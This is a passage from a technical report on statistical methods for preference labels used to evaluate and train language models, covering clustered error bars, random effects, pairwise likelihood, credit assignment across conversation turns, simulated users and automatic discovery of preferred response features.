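After fitting a model, an analyst can calculate the design effect for each coefficient without estimating ρ separately, by dividing the cluster-robust standard error by the ordinary one and squaring the result.

### Keeping one label per cluster

The simplest remedy is to keep one label from each cluster and use the ordinary standard error. This requires only that the clusters be independent of each other. In the list example, it leaves 100 labels, compared with an effective sample size of 174 for the full data. The loss is much greater with large clusters. Keeping one choice per annotator in Community Alignment would leave 3,603 choices, compared with an effective sample size of 56,000 for the full data if ρ is 0.05.

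The choice of which label to keep also affects what the estimate means. Keeping the last vote in each conversation, as the study of Compar:IA did, gives more weight to late turns than a random selection would. Keeping one label per conversation is not enough to make the labels independent if the same person had several conversations.

Thinning the data to one random label per annotator is still a useful check. If the resulting estimate clearly differs from the one based on the full dataset, annotators who gave many labels probably have different preferences from those who gave few. The analyst must then decide whose preferences the estimate should describe.

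### Cluster-robust standard errors

A cluster-robust standard error keeps every label and extends the earlier correction for rankings to any kind of cluster. After fitting the usual logistic regression, the analyst adds up the contributions within each cluster g:

s_g = Σ x_t (y_t − p_t), over the labels in g

With a single coefficient, its estimated variance is

(Σ s_g²) / H², where H = Σ p_t (1 − p_t) x_t²

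The first sum runs over clusters and the second over labels. With several coefficients, the formula becomes H⁻¹ (Σ s_g s_gᵀ) H⁻¹. Statisticians call it a sandwich because the sum sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

In the earlier example, 100 people each cast the same vote four times, and 58 of them voted for A. The estimated probability is 0.58, so H is 400 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 97.4. The ordinary variance of the log-odds is 1/97.4, which gives a standard error of 0.10. Each supporter of A contributes 4 × 0.42 = 1.68 and each supporter of B contributes 4 × (−0.58) = −2.32. The squares of these contributions add up to 390 over the 100 people, so the clustered variance is 390/97.4², which gives a standard error of 0.20, the same as for 100 single votes.

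The analyst can use the formula without knowing ρ, even if ρ varies between clusters, but the clusters must be independent and there must be many of them.

Analysts of AI evaluations have clustered labels differently depending on the study design. *CoArena* (2026), which describes an arena for computer-using agents, clusters votes by human judge because each judge casts many votes. Users submit each task only once, so clustering by task would put every vote in its own cluster and leave the uncertainty estimate unchanged.

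*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) clusters by conversation pair because an ambiguous pair will fool many AI judges at once. It tested 21 judges on 652 pairs of conversations, with a flaw planted in one conversation of each pair. A judge succeeded only if it identified the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. A Bradley–Terry model treated each attempt as a match between a judge and a conversation pair.

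The best judge scored 1,959 ± 80 and the second 1,867 ± 65 on the chess-style scale. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 92-point gap would have a margin of about ±103. But both judges saw the same conversation pairs, so testing the gap also requires the covariance of their scores.

The model also estimates a difficulty for each conversation pair, which already accounts for much of the tendency of all judges to get ambiguous pairs wrong. Clustering accounts for the remaining correlation, such as similar judges failing on the same pairs. Clustering cannot give a trustworthy interval for the difficulty of a single pair, because only one cluster contains direct evidence about it. Tang and colleagues nevertheless report such intervals.

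*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested clustering in simulations where the true win probability was known. For each prompt, five AI judges compared the same two responses. When the analysis treated the labels as independent, the 95% intervals contained the true win probability only 83% to 84% of the time. Clustering by prompt raised coverage to between 94.4% and 95.2%. The original intervals should therefore have been about 1.4 times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of 2.

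The simulated judges also favoured the response in one position, longer responses and responses from their own model family. When the statistical model left out these biases, its clustered intervals contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 labels and 36% with 10,000. The percentage fell because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

### Resampling whole clusters

An analyst can also resample whole annotators, as with whole rankings earlier. This method is called the cluster bootstrap, and it counts someone drawn twice as two people. The analyst refits the model to each of about 1,000 resamples and takes the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval.

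This method relies on the same assumptions as the sandwich formula, but it also works for quantities with no simple variance formula, such as the chance that a model is really in the top three. Resampling conversations instead of annotators would ignore the correlation that an annotator's tastes create between their conversations.

Resampling can fail for models with few votes. If a resample contains only wins for a model, its fitted utility is infinite. Refitting a large reward model 1,000 times also takes too much compute, but a developer who only wants error bars for the model's test accuracy can keep the model fixed and resample the annotators in the test set.

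### When there are few clusters

Both methods estimate the variation between clusters from the observed clusters, so five annotators provide only five totals, whether each gave ten labels or ten thousand. Even in the ideal case of equal clusters with normally distributed totals, a nominal 95% interval using the usual multiplier of 1.96 contains the true value about 88% of the time with five clusters and 92% with ten. Using a t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one corrects this ideal case by raising the multiplier to 2.78 for five clusters and 2.26 for ten.

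When clusters differ in size, the effective number of clusters is smaller than the actual number. In the HH-RLHF illustration above, 20 of the 143 workers supply 80% of the labels, so the full group provides about as much information on the variation between people as 31 workers who each label the same amount.

If each annotator gave many labels, the analyst can fit the model separately for each person and treat the coefficients as the data. With ten annotators, there are ten coefficients, and an ordinary t interval for their average is valid if they are roughly normally distributed. The interval is for the coefficient averaged over people, not over labels.

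When there are too few labels per person for this, one option is the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every resample and randomly flips the signs of all the prediction errors in a cluster together. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), cited in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), introduced the method for linear regression. For yes-or-no labels, the analyst can flip the signs of the cluster totals s_g instead.

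### Random effects answer a different question

The methods so far correct the error bars without changing the fitted utilities. A random-effects model instead describes how annotators differ, by giving each one a deviation from the average and assuming that these deviations follow a distribution, usually a normal one.

The most common version, which gives each person a single deviation, does little for pairwise labels. If someone adds the same amount to the utility of both responses, it cancels. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that a judge's age cannot enter the model for this reason unless it interacts with the items. A personal constant added after taking the difference would only describe a habit of picking the left or right response. The deviations must therefore apply to the items, so that annotator a's utility for item i is

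u_(a,i) = u_i + b_(a,i)

where b_(a,i) is how much more or less than average this person likes the item.

The average utilities in this model describe a typical individual, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit describes the population. Suppose half of all annotators prefer A to B at odds of 9:1 and the other half are indifferent. Their average log-odds are half of log 9, which corresponds to odds of 3:1. But A wins 70% of the pooled votes, the average of 90% and 50%, which corresponds to odds of 2.33:1.

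Both figures are correct. A leaderboard that predicts the next vote from an unknown visitor needs 2.33:1, and a developer who wants to know how strongly a typical person prefers A needs 3:1. The gap comes from averaging probabilities rather than log-odds, so more data won't close it. The larger coefficient doesn't mean that random effects removed a bias.

Liu and colleagues found the same thing in AI judges that favour one position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of being first. But when the responses are close in quality, the judge then appears only 36% as sensitive to differences in quality as it is within each order. Among 15 real judges, the loss of sensitivity from leaving position out of the model closely matched the predicted loss. Balanced placement therefore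 preserves which response ranks higher, but not the size of the utility gap.

A random-effects model gives less weight to the hundredth label from one person than to the first label from another, and it can predict an individual's choices. But both its estimates and its error bars can be wrong if people differ in ways the model omits, or if their deviations from the average are related to which responses they see. An analyst can guard against some of this by using cluster-robust errors with the random-effects model too.

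### Pairwise likelihood

Random-effects models are hard to fit when each annotator has a separate deviation for every item. The probability of one annotator's labels is an average over all the deviations that annotator could have, which with n items is an integral in n − 1 dimensions. Cattelan's running example has 303 students comparing six universities, so it requires 303 five-dimensional integrals each time the fitting program tries new parameter values. A leaderboard with 50 models would require 49-dimensional integrals.

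Pairwise likelihood avoids this by considering only two labels at a time. (The name refers to pairs of labels, not pairs of responses.) For each annotator, the analyst multiplies together the joint probabilities of every two labels:

L_a = ∏ P(y_s, y_t), over all pairs of labels s and t from annotator a

If the random parts of the utilities are normal, each term needs only a two-dimensional normal probability, which is quick to compute. Someone who makes all six comparisons among four items contributes 15 terms.

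The product uses each label several times, so it is not the true probability of all the labels. The estimates are still consistent if the model for each pair of labels is right. The analyst computes the standard errors using the sandwich formula with annotators as clusters.

Cattelan tested pairwise likelihood on simulated data from 100 judges who each compared all six pairs of four items. The test compared it with full maximum likelihood, which is still possible with four items, and with a common three-stage shortcut that first estimates the correlations between labels and then fits the model to them. In the first simulation, all three methods gave nearly the same results. The 95% intervals from pairwise likelihood contained the true average utilities 93.0% to 96.4% of the time.

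The second simulation let tastes vary more for some items than for others and used a more complicated model of inconsistent choices. Full likelihood gave the best estimates, though its fitting program sometimes stopped at the wrong solution. The largest bias in the average estimates was 16% for pairwise likelihood and 44% for the shortcut. Intervals for the average utilities remained accurate, but those for variances and covariances contained the true value only 91% to 94% of the time. A hundred judges were therefore barely enough to estimate how tastes vary, though they were enough to estimate average preferences.

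Pairwise likelihood suits a small set of items that many people compare repeatedly, such as a handful of language models. It works poorly for individual responses because most of them appear in only one choice event. It also gives annotators with many labels too much influence unless the analyst adjusts the weights. Someone with 67 labels contributes 2,211 pairs of labels and someone with 19 contributes 171, so the first annotator has 3.5 times as many labels but 13 times the weight. Dividing each annotator's log-likelihood by one less than their number of labels makes the weight proportional to the number of labels.

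### Choosing between clusters that overlap

When one kind of cluster contains another, it is usually right to cluster by the larger one. Every conversation in Community Alignment belongs to one annotator, so clustering by annotator also accounts for dependence within conversations.

Other clusters cut across each other. An annotator judges many prompts, and in Community Alignment many annotators judge the same prompt. An analyst can allow for both by calculating the variance three times:

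V = V_annotator + V_prompt − V_both

The last term treats each combination of annotator and prompt as a cluster, and subtracting it avoids counting the same dependence twice. The formula needs many annotators and many prompts, and it can produce a negative variance when there are few of either.

Whether to cluster by prompt also depends on what the result should apply to. If it only needs to apply to the prompts in the dataset, they are fixed and add no uncertainty, but if it should also apply to new prompts, the choice of prompts is part of the uncertainty. Yang and Chen (2026) show how much this can matter in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They calculated how strongly the sampling errors in the test scores of five closely related models were correlated. The median correlation was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled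 whole subjects in one of the tests, which allows for a different mix of subjects.

Language models can be clusters too. A leaderboard estimates a separate utility for each model, so it already accounts for each model's overall quality. But an analyst studying whether bold text wins votes may have a million votes from only 50 models, each with its own writing style. Clustering by pair of models isn't enough, because votes on A against B and votes on A against C both involve A. Dyadic standard errors allow for correlation between any two votes that share a model.

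Yang and Chen trained 20 variants of one model and tested whether pairs with similar training settings also gave similar test answers. Dyadic errors account for each variant appearing in 19 of the 190 pairs, but not for all the pairs using the same test questions. When they resampled the questions, the effect of training length was clearly different from zero. When they instead shuffled the training settings among the variants, the effect was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.57). Resampling the questions shows how precisely the test measured these 20 variants, but a claim about training in general must also account for the uncertainty from having only 20 variants.

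### When the data do not identify the voter

All of these methods need an identifier to group labels by person, and neither Arena's 2025 release nor Compar:IA's release has one. Clustering by session or conversation is still worthwhile, but it treats labels from the same person's separate visits as independent.

An analyst can show how much this might matter. Arena's users averaged 2.7 conversations each in the data behind its 2024 paper. If a typical vote came from someone with 2.7 votes and ρ were 0.05, the standard error should be 4% larger. If a few users cast so many votes that a typical vote came from someone with 50, it should be 86% larger. A difference between two models that disappears under the second assumption is not well established. Only the site's operator can check which assumption is more accurate.

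### Matching the method to the data

| Data or question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One label per person, each prompt used once | Ordinary standard errors, or a sandwich without clusters | People may have voted more than once |
| Several turns or conversations per person, many people | Cluster-robust errors by annotator | A few people may supply most of the labels |
| Uncertainty about a rank or another complicated quantity | Resample whole annotators | Models with few votes can get infinite utilities |
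| Few people, many labels each | Fit each person separately and use a t interval | The result describes the average person, not the average label |
| Few people, few labels each | Wild cluster bootstrap | No method can make up for too few people |
| Many people judging the same prompts | Cluster by annotator and by prompt | Too few of either |
| Several AI judges per prompt | Cluster by prompt | Habits the judges share, which bias the estimate |
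| How a particular or typical person chooses | Random effects | Wrong assumptions about how people differ |
| A few items that everyone compares, and how tastes for them are related | Pairwise likelihood | Imprecise estimates of variances and correlations |
| No identifier for people | Cluster by conversation or session, then try several design effects | The true design effect remains unknown |

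## What does a judgement of a whole conversation say about its turns?

Clustering labels by annotator corrects the error bars but doesn't change what each label measures. A conversation-level label compares two whole conversations, so it reflects things that no single turn reveals, such as whether the user eventually got what they needed. But it doesn't show which turns were responsible, and training methods differ mainly in how they assign that responsibility.

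### Conversation-level labels fix only sums

To extend the Bradley–Terry model to conversations, analysts usually give each turn a reward, r, and add the rewards up:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R_A − R_B), with R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

Suppose the woman from the earlier example asks two assistants whether to lend her brother money. Assistant A first asks whether he has repaid earlier loans and then gives advice. Assistant B tells her to lend, then changes its advice when she mentions the unpaid loan. If three raters in four prefer A's conversation, the odds are 3:1 and A's total is 1.10 higher. That difference may come entirely from the first turn, or A's first turn may be worth 0.40 less than B's and its second turn 1.50 more. Both explanations predict that A wins 75% of the time, so no number of labels on these two conversations can show which is correct.

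Dividing a conversation's total reward among its turns takes further assumptions or data. An analyst can assume that one formula gives the reward of every turn and fit it to the totals. If each concrete example in a reply adds 0.3, conversations with two more examples should have totals 0.6 higher, and comparing many conversations would reveal the 0.3. This assumes that an example is worth as much at the fifth turn as at the first. An analyst can also compare conversations that share every turn but the last, so that the shared rewards cancel. This is harder for an early turn, because a different first reply usually leads to a different second message.

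Summing rewards over turns also makes a conversation's length affect its total. Adding a constant to every utility changes no prediction when single responses are compared, but adding 0.5 to the reward of every turn raises the total of a six-turn conversation by 1 relative to a four-turn one. The fitted model must therefore assign a positive or negative value to an extra turn in itself, even though people may talk longer to a language model because they already like it.

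Nor is a sum always the right way to combine turns. One dangerous reply can ruin a conversation with nine good ones.

### A clarifying question that loses the turn and wins the conversation

Suppose raters who see only the first turn prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question 60% of the time, but conversations that open with the question beat those that open with the answer 70% of the time.

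The majority preference can switch between the first turn and the end of the conversation even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a request has two meanings, and 60% of people intend the more common one. One response assumes that meaning and answers directly, while the other asks which meaning is intended. At the first turn, the 60% prefer the answer and the other 40% prefer the question. By the end, everyone who got the question has the right answer. The 40% all prefer the conversation that began with the question, and the 60%, who get the right answer either way, split evenly. In total, 40% + 30% = 70% of people prefer the conversation that began with the question.

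A model trained on the turn-level labels would learn to answer right away, while one trained on the conversation-level labels would learn to ask a question first. Which is better depends on how much people mind the delay. The conversation that opened with the question still wins overall if more than a sixth of the 60% choose it.

An analyst who fitted the additive model to both sets of labels would conclude that the later turns contribute odds of 3.5:1 in favour of the question, since its odds must be multiplied by 3.5 to go from 2:3 to 7:3. In this example, that figure comes from mixing people who needed the question with people who didn't, and it doesn't describe the quality of any reply.

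The 70% also depends on what happens after the question. If the model ignored the user's clarification, asking would only have wasted time. The question's value therefore depends on the model and the users who continue the conversation, so it can change during training. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called a Q-value, the expected final outcome after a given reply to a given history if the model then continues as it does now. To estimate it fairly, a designer should choose at random whether the model opens with a question. Otherwise, a model that asks questions mainly when requests are hard would make questions look worse than they are.

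In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) propose labelling the first turn only after seeing what it leads to. They took search questions with several accepted answers and simulated one user for each answer. A direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies, and a clarifying question's score is the share who get their answer after replying to it. If four users want four different answers, a direct answer can score at most 25% and a good clarifying question up to 100%. They prefer the direct answer when scores tie, which discourages needless questions.

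Across three base models, training on these labels improved F1, a measure of overlap between the model's answers and the accepted ones, by 4% to 5% compared with ordinary labels. It also improved the models' decisions about when to ask by 3%. The simulated users knew exactly which answer they wanted and never minded being asked, so the experiment tests the benefit of clarification but leaves out most of its drawbacks.

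### Which kind of judgement separates two models?

Researchers faced the same choice when evaluating chatbots before ChatGPT. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five evaluation methods on four models far weaker than today's. The main model was BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters. The other three were the same model without a minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version without fine-tuning on dialogue.

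Crowdworkers chatted with the models for six turns per side. In one method, they chose between the two models' replies at every turn, and the chosen reply continued the conversation. In two others, they read a pair of finished conversations, either between a person and a model or between a model and itself. In the last two, they talked to a single model, marked each reply as they went and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The table shows how often BlenderBot won when the question was which model people would prefer for a long conversation.

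| What differed | Choice at each turn | Two finished conversations | Two self-chats | Marks for each reply | Rating of one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Model size | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Dialogue fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. Showing both models side by side made the difference in length obvious, while rating whole conversations best separated the two model sizes. Choosing between replies at each turn was by far the best way to distinguish the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. The time each method needed to reach a statistically significant result followed roughly the same pattern.

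The 93% makes the turn-by-turn method look better than it is, because it is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won most of turns two to six. BlenderBot won 82% of those turns individually, and five independent choices at that rate would produce a majority 96% of the time. For reply length, the win rate on individual turns was 67%, which would produce a majority in 80% of conversations if choices were independent, but the actual figure was 74%. Both majority figures are lower than independence would give, as they would be if choices within a conversation were positively correlated. Even without the majority rule, choosing at each turn was ahead on fine-tuning (82% against 70%) and behind on length (67% against 77%).

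The comparison also confounds the level of the label with the rater's role, because people who chose at each turn were taking part in the conversation, while those who compared finished conversations were only reading. Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsense is easier to notice when it is a reply to your own message. Choosing at each turn may miss a model's habit of repeating or contradicting itself, because both models continue from a history that contains replies by each.

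When Smith and colleagues regressed the final ratings on the marks for each reply, later turns tended to have larger coefficients. The researchers suspect that people remember recent turns best. If so, a model that adds up rewards with equal weights will overestimate how much early turns affect the final rating.

Judges who took no part in a conversation may also be wrong about whether it succeeded. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) compares AI judges that score one conversation at a time with those that look at two together, and checks both against the participants' reports of success.

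Chen and colleagues used InterMT's human labels for turns and conversations to train judge models on one level and test them on the other. The models transferred in both directions, but better from conversations to turns. However, the annotators scored the turns first and then based their judgements of the whole conversation on those scores, which weakens the evidence that the two levels agree.

They also conclude that AI judges match people better on turns than on conversations, which holds for the judges' scores but not for their choices between two candidates. In those choices, the judges agreed with people on 52.7% of pairs of turns and 52.5% of pairs of conversations, both close to chance. These figures are averages over five models from 2024 and early 2025, each tested with and without written reasons.

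### Training on comparisons of whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, drop both the per-turn rewards and the Bradley–Terry formula. They look for a model whose conversations no other model's would beat more than half the time, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium. Such a model exists even if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), works as follows:

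1. From the same opening, the current model holds two separate conversations with a user.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs of conversations, estimates the probability that one beats the other.
3. A value model estimates, from each unfinished conversation, how likely it is to end up preferred. A reply earns credit if it raises this estimate.
4. The training program makes replies with positive credit more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.
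5. The updated model then plays against itself again.

The clarifying question wins 70% of the time against a direct answer. If the model currently asks it in half of its conversations, a conversation that opens with the question wins 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 60% of the time against this model, and one that opens with the answer wins 40%. The average is 50%, so the question gets +10 points of credit and the answer −10. Once the model always asks, asking wins 50% of the time and answering would win 30%, so switching to answering would lower its win rate.

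The rival conversation in this calculation starts from the opening message, not from the turn that receives credit. A reply can therefore earn credit because its conversation beats others that took a completely different path. Turn-level labels don't include such comparisons.

Shani and colleagues prove that, for a problem small enough to list every possible state, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates. The version for language models simplifies the update, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

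MTPO was tested on a teacher model that had to teach a topic to a simulated student with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the results. With a 770-million-parameter model, the better variant of MTPO beat the model before reinforcement learning in 91% of comparisons. It also beat ordinary training on turn-level labels in 72% and training with a Bradley–Terry reward model for whole conversations in 71%.

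At this size, the conversation-level reward model beat its turn-level counterpart only 55% of the time, so moving from turns to conversations was not the main source of the gain. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did so 82% of the time. How much the label's level matters therefore seems to vary a good deal.

One of Shani and colleagues' baselines resembled the double-turn idea. It continued the conversation from each of two replies, judged the finished conversations, and used the result to label the replies. With a different AI judge, the conversation-level reward model still beat this baseline 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels become outdated as the model changes, because they are based on how the old model would have continued the conversation.

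In another test, the model played a car dealer, and the true reward was the sale price. MTPO used only judgements of which of two conversations had gone better, yet it scored 57.1, nearly as high as the 58.4 from training on the price itself.

### Histories the model did not write

Developers often train on multi-turn data by treating everything before the last reply as a long prompt. The model then trains on histories that contain another model's replies, but in use the histories contain its own. This mismatch is called covariate shift. For example, if the other model's replies never included clarifying questions, the new model gets no training in using the answers.

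Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, address it with a method called REFUEL:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user until the end of the conversation.
2. The program picks a turn at random, returns to the history at that point, and has the model write another reply and finish the conversation again.
3. An existing reward model scores both conversations, giving R and R′.
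4. The program adjusts the model so that its change in preference between the two replies, y and y′, matches the difference in scores.

If h is the shared history, the last step uses least squares to make

(1/η) × [log(π_new(y | h) / π_old(y | h)) − log(π_new(y′ | h) / π_old(y′ | h))]

as close as possible to R − R′, where η controls the size of the update. Everything before the chosen turn is the same in both conversations, so the difference in scores reflects only the two replies and what followed them. A single difference is noisy, because the user might happen to react badly to the better reply, but its average is the difference between the two Q-values. This solves the credit problem with extra data, namely a second continuation from the same point. It does assume a numerical score for each conversation, unlike MTPO.

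Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with those of the original model in 500 test conversations of five turns. The four versions below use the same regression but differ in which histories and turns they train on.

| Histories in training | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
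|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Logged | Any, scored at the end | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The model's own | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The model's own (REFUEL) | Any, scored at the end | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Using the model's own histories adds about 2.7 points to the average win rate, training every turn adds about the same, and doing both adds 5.1. A single win rate based on 500 conversations has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the consistent pattern is more convincing than any one gap. The improvement comes late in the conversation, and REFUEL does worse than the simplest version at the first turn. REFUEL also beats the untrained 70-billion-parameter model at turns four and five, although the larger model is well ahead at the first turn and on average.

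### Why direct preference optimisation does not extend easily

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on a pair of responses because the normalising constant in the responses' rewards depends only on the prompt and cancels (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

In a conversation, each turn has its own constant, which depends on the history at that turn. Two conversations soon have different histories, so the constants no longer cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, avoid this by changing the penalty. They limit how far the overall frequency of situations and replies drifts, rather than how far the model's replies drift in each situation, which makes the constant the same in every situation. They also normalise for length, because the preferred and rejected conversations may have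 different numbers of turns.

A simpler approach treats the whole conversation as one long response to the opening message, which leaves only one constant. The derivation then wrongly assumes that training can change everything in the conversation, including the user's messages. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies this approach to models that reason and use tools over several steps, and acknowledges that the supervision is coarse. The loss raises the probability of every step in the preferred sequence by the same rule, so if a conversation is preferred despite a poor second reply, training makes that reply more likely too.

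### Recent work adds information about each turn

GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, has the same weakness, because it gives each conversation a single score, relative to other conversations with the same opening. Some newer methods, such as GiGPO (2025), compare steps taken from the same situation in different attempts. This comparison suits tasks where the same situations recur, but conversations with a person usually diverge after the first reply.

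*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each reply in an emotional-support conversation by using an AI judge that scores every turn. The judge scores three kinds of unmet need in a simulated user, and the straight-line distance of these scores from zero measures how much support the user still lacks. If the needs are 6, 8 and 0, the distance is 10. A reply that reduces them to 3, 4 and 0 cuts the distance by 5, so its reward is 5. MICA puts this immediate reward and the discounted rewards from that turn onwards on a comparable scale, then gives the reply an equal mixture of the two.

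These rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the total depends only on how the conversation ended. The baselines in the table use the same judge, so comparing them shows what dividing the reward among turns contributes. The scores come from EMPA, a benchmark of long emotional-support conversations.

| Credit for each reply | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 68.9 |
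| The conversation's total | 31.7 | 74.2 |
| Its own immediate reward | 50.3 | 78.3 |
| Immediate and later rewards (MICA) | 58.2 | 84.2 |

Dividing the credit clearly helped, but the training environment was built from EMPA. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, MICA improved the larger model by only 1.7 points on each. Its delayed credit can also differ between equally good replies. Suppose two conversations both end with every need met, but one had a distance of 10 left before the fifth turn and the other had 2. Ignoring discounting, the fifth reply gets a delayed credit of 10 in the first conversation and 2 in the second.

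Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, use a preference function that compares individual steps drawn from two models' long-run behaviour, rather than final outcomes as in MTPO. The best model is one whose steps are, on average, at least as good as any other model's. They prove that, under standard conditions, such a model can choose its next step from the current state alone, and that finding it exactly takes computation that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. Their practical algorithm generally learned faster than an earlier preference-based method on 13 simulated control tasks of up to 2,048 steps, most of them involving robot movement.

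None of those tasks involved dialogue, where the results would be less useful. The current state of a conversation is normally its whole history, so looking only at the current state still means considering everything that came before. People would also have to compare, say, the third turn of one conversation with the seventh turn of another, and none of the datasets described earlier contains such comparisons.

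### Simulated users

The multi-turn dialogue experiments above rely heavily on simulated users. These methods need thousands of new conversations with each version of the model. REFUEL also has to continue the same conversation twice, and a person would still remember the first continuation when starting the second.

Simulating a user who patiently answers every question doesn't show the drawbacks of asking. In the clarifying example, asking would be the worse choice if enough users were impatient, but a model trained with simulated users who are always patient would still ask.

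The same AI often fills several roles, which makes this worse. In the teaching experiment, Gemini Ultra wrote the conversations that the simulated student learned from, labelled the preferences and judged the final models. In MICA's main experiments, one Qwen model played both the user and the judge during training. Replacing the judge with two other models changed the EMPA scores by less than 3 points, but the simulated user stayed the same. A model could therefore learn to please one AI's imitation of a distressed person, and changing the judge would not reveal it.

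Gao and colleagues also tested REFUEL with questions that people had written, taken from existing datasets. On Anthropic's conversations, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with its reference, against 80.2% for the best alternative. The questions were fixed before the conversation began, so they could not depend on what the model wrote. In such a test a clarifying question never gets an answer, so asking one does not help the model.

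## How can the features people prefer be estimated from such data?

Analysts regress people's choices on features of the responses, such as brevity, lists or frank opinions, to estimate which ones people prefer. *What's In My Human Feedback?* presents a method that also finds the features automatically. The method takes pairs of responses as input, so data with four candidates per turn must first be reduced to pairs, which affects both the effect sizes and the error bars.

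### From pairs of responses to named features

Movva and colleagues analyse a dataset in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The program subtracts the numbers for response B from those for response A.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences. This is a small neural network that must reconstruct its input from only a few active features, here about four per pair. A feature is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does.
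3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". It makes five attempts. For 300 other pairs, a second model marks which response fits each description better. The researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's values, and drop the feature if even that match is not significant.
4. A logistic regression predicts the label from one feature at a time, with length held constant:

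P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The researchers also report the effect as the change in A's predicted win rate when A, rather than B, has more of the feature.

The labels are used only in the fourth step. The first three steps therefore show what a dataset can measure before anyone pays for labels, and they can't select features that happen to fit the labels by chance. Each feature has its own regression, so the effects of overlapping features should not be added together. In Community Alignment, for example, "uses narrative prose, not lists" lowers the win rate by 48 percentage points and "provides unstructured narrative prose without an outline or letter template" lowers it by 35, but a response may well have both features.

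### How well the features explain the labels

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers and tested how well all the features together predicted the remaining labels. Across five datasets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, and a fine-tuned reward model averaged 0.766. On Arena, the features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF they captured only 30%.

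The features also match many of the reasons Community Alignment's annotators gave for their choices. An AI judge found that at least one of a pair's four active features matched the annotator's explanation 60.4% of the time. At least one of four randomly drawn inactive features matched 33.3% of the time, so some of the agreement comes from feature descriptions broad enough to fit many explanations.

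Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, are common to several datasets. Others differ in direction between datasets. For example, flippant jokes make a response more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Combining these datasets for training therefore mixes contradictory labels.

The analysis can also identify labels to correct. Arena voters disliked refusals, as described at the start of this report, and often chose unsafe content over a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. The model was 46.2% accurate on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, compared with 8.9% for the base model. Its other scores stayed about the same.

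Inverse Constitutional AI, a 2025 method by Findeis and colleagues, uses a language model to propose principles that explain individual pairs, then groups and ranks the proposals. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, taking the top ten features from each on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features per method, 43 of theirs and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted the labels. With both sets in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to find broad principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and it did not find Arena voters' preference for unsafe responses. But it did better on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features and four from the other method remained significant in the joint regression. Since each method found features the other missed, an analyst could reasonably use both.

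### How rankings and conversations became pairs

For PRISM, the regression used only the top-against-bottom pairs, while the autoencoder was also trained on the other pairs, which were treated as ties. If the regression pairs were selected this way at every turn, about 71% of them came from later turns, before any filtering. Using all possible pairs would have reduced that share to 29%. The PRISM results may therefore mostly describe choices between two samples from a model that the participant already liked.

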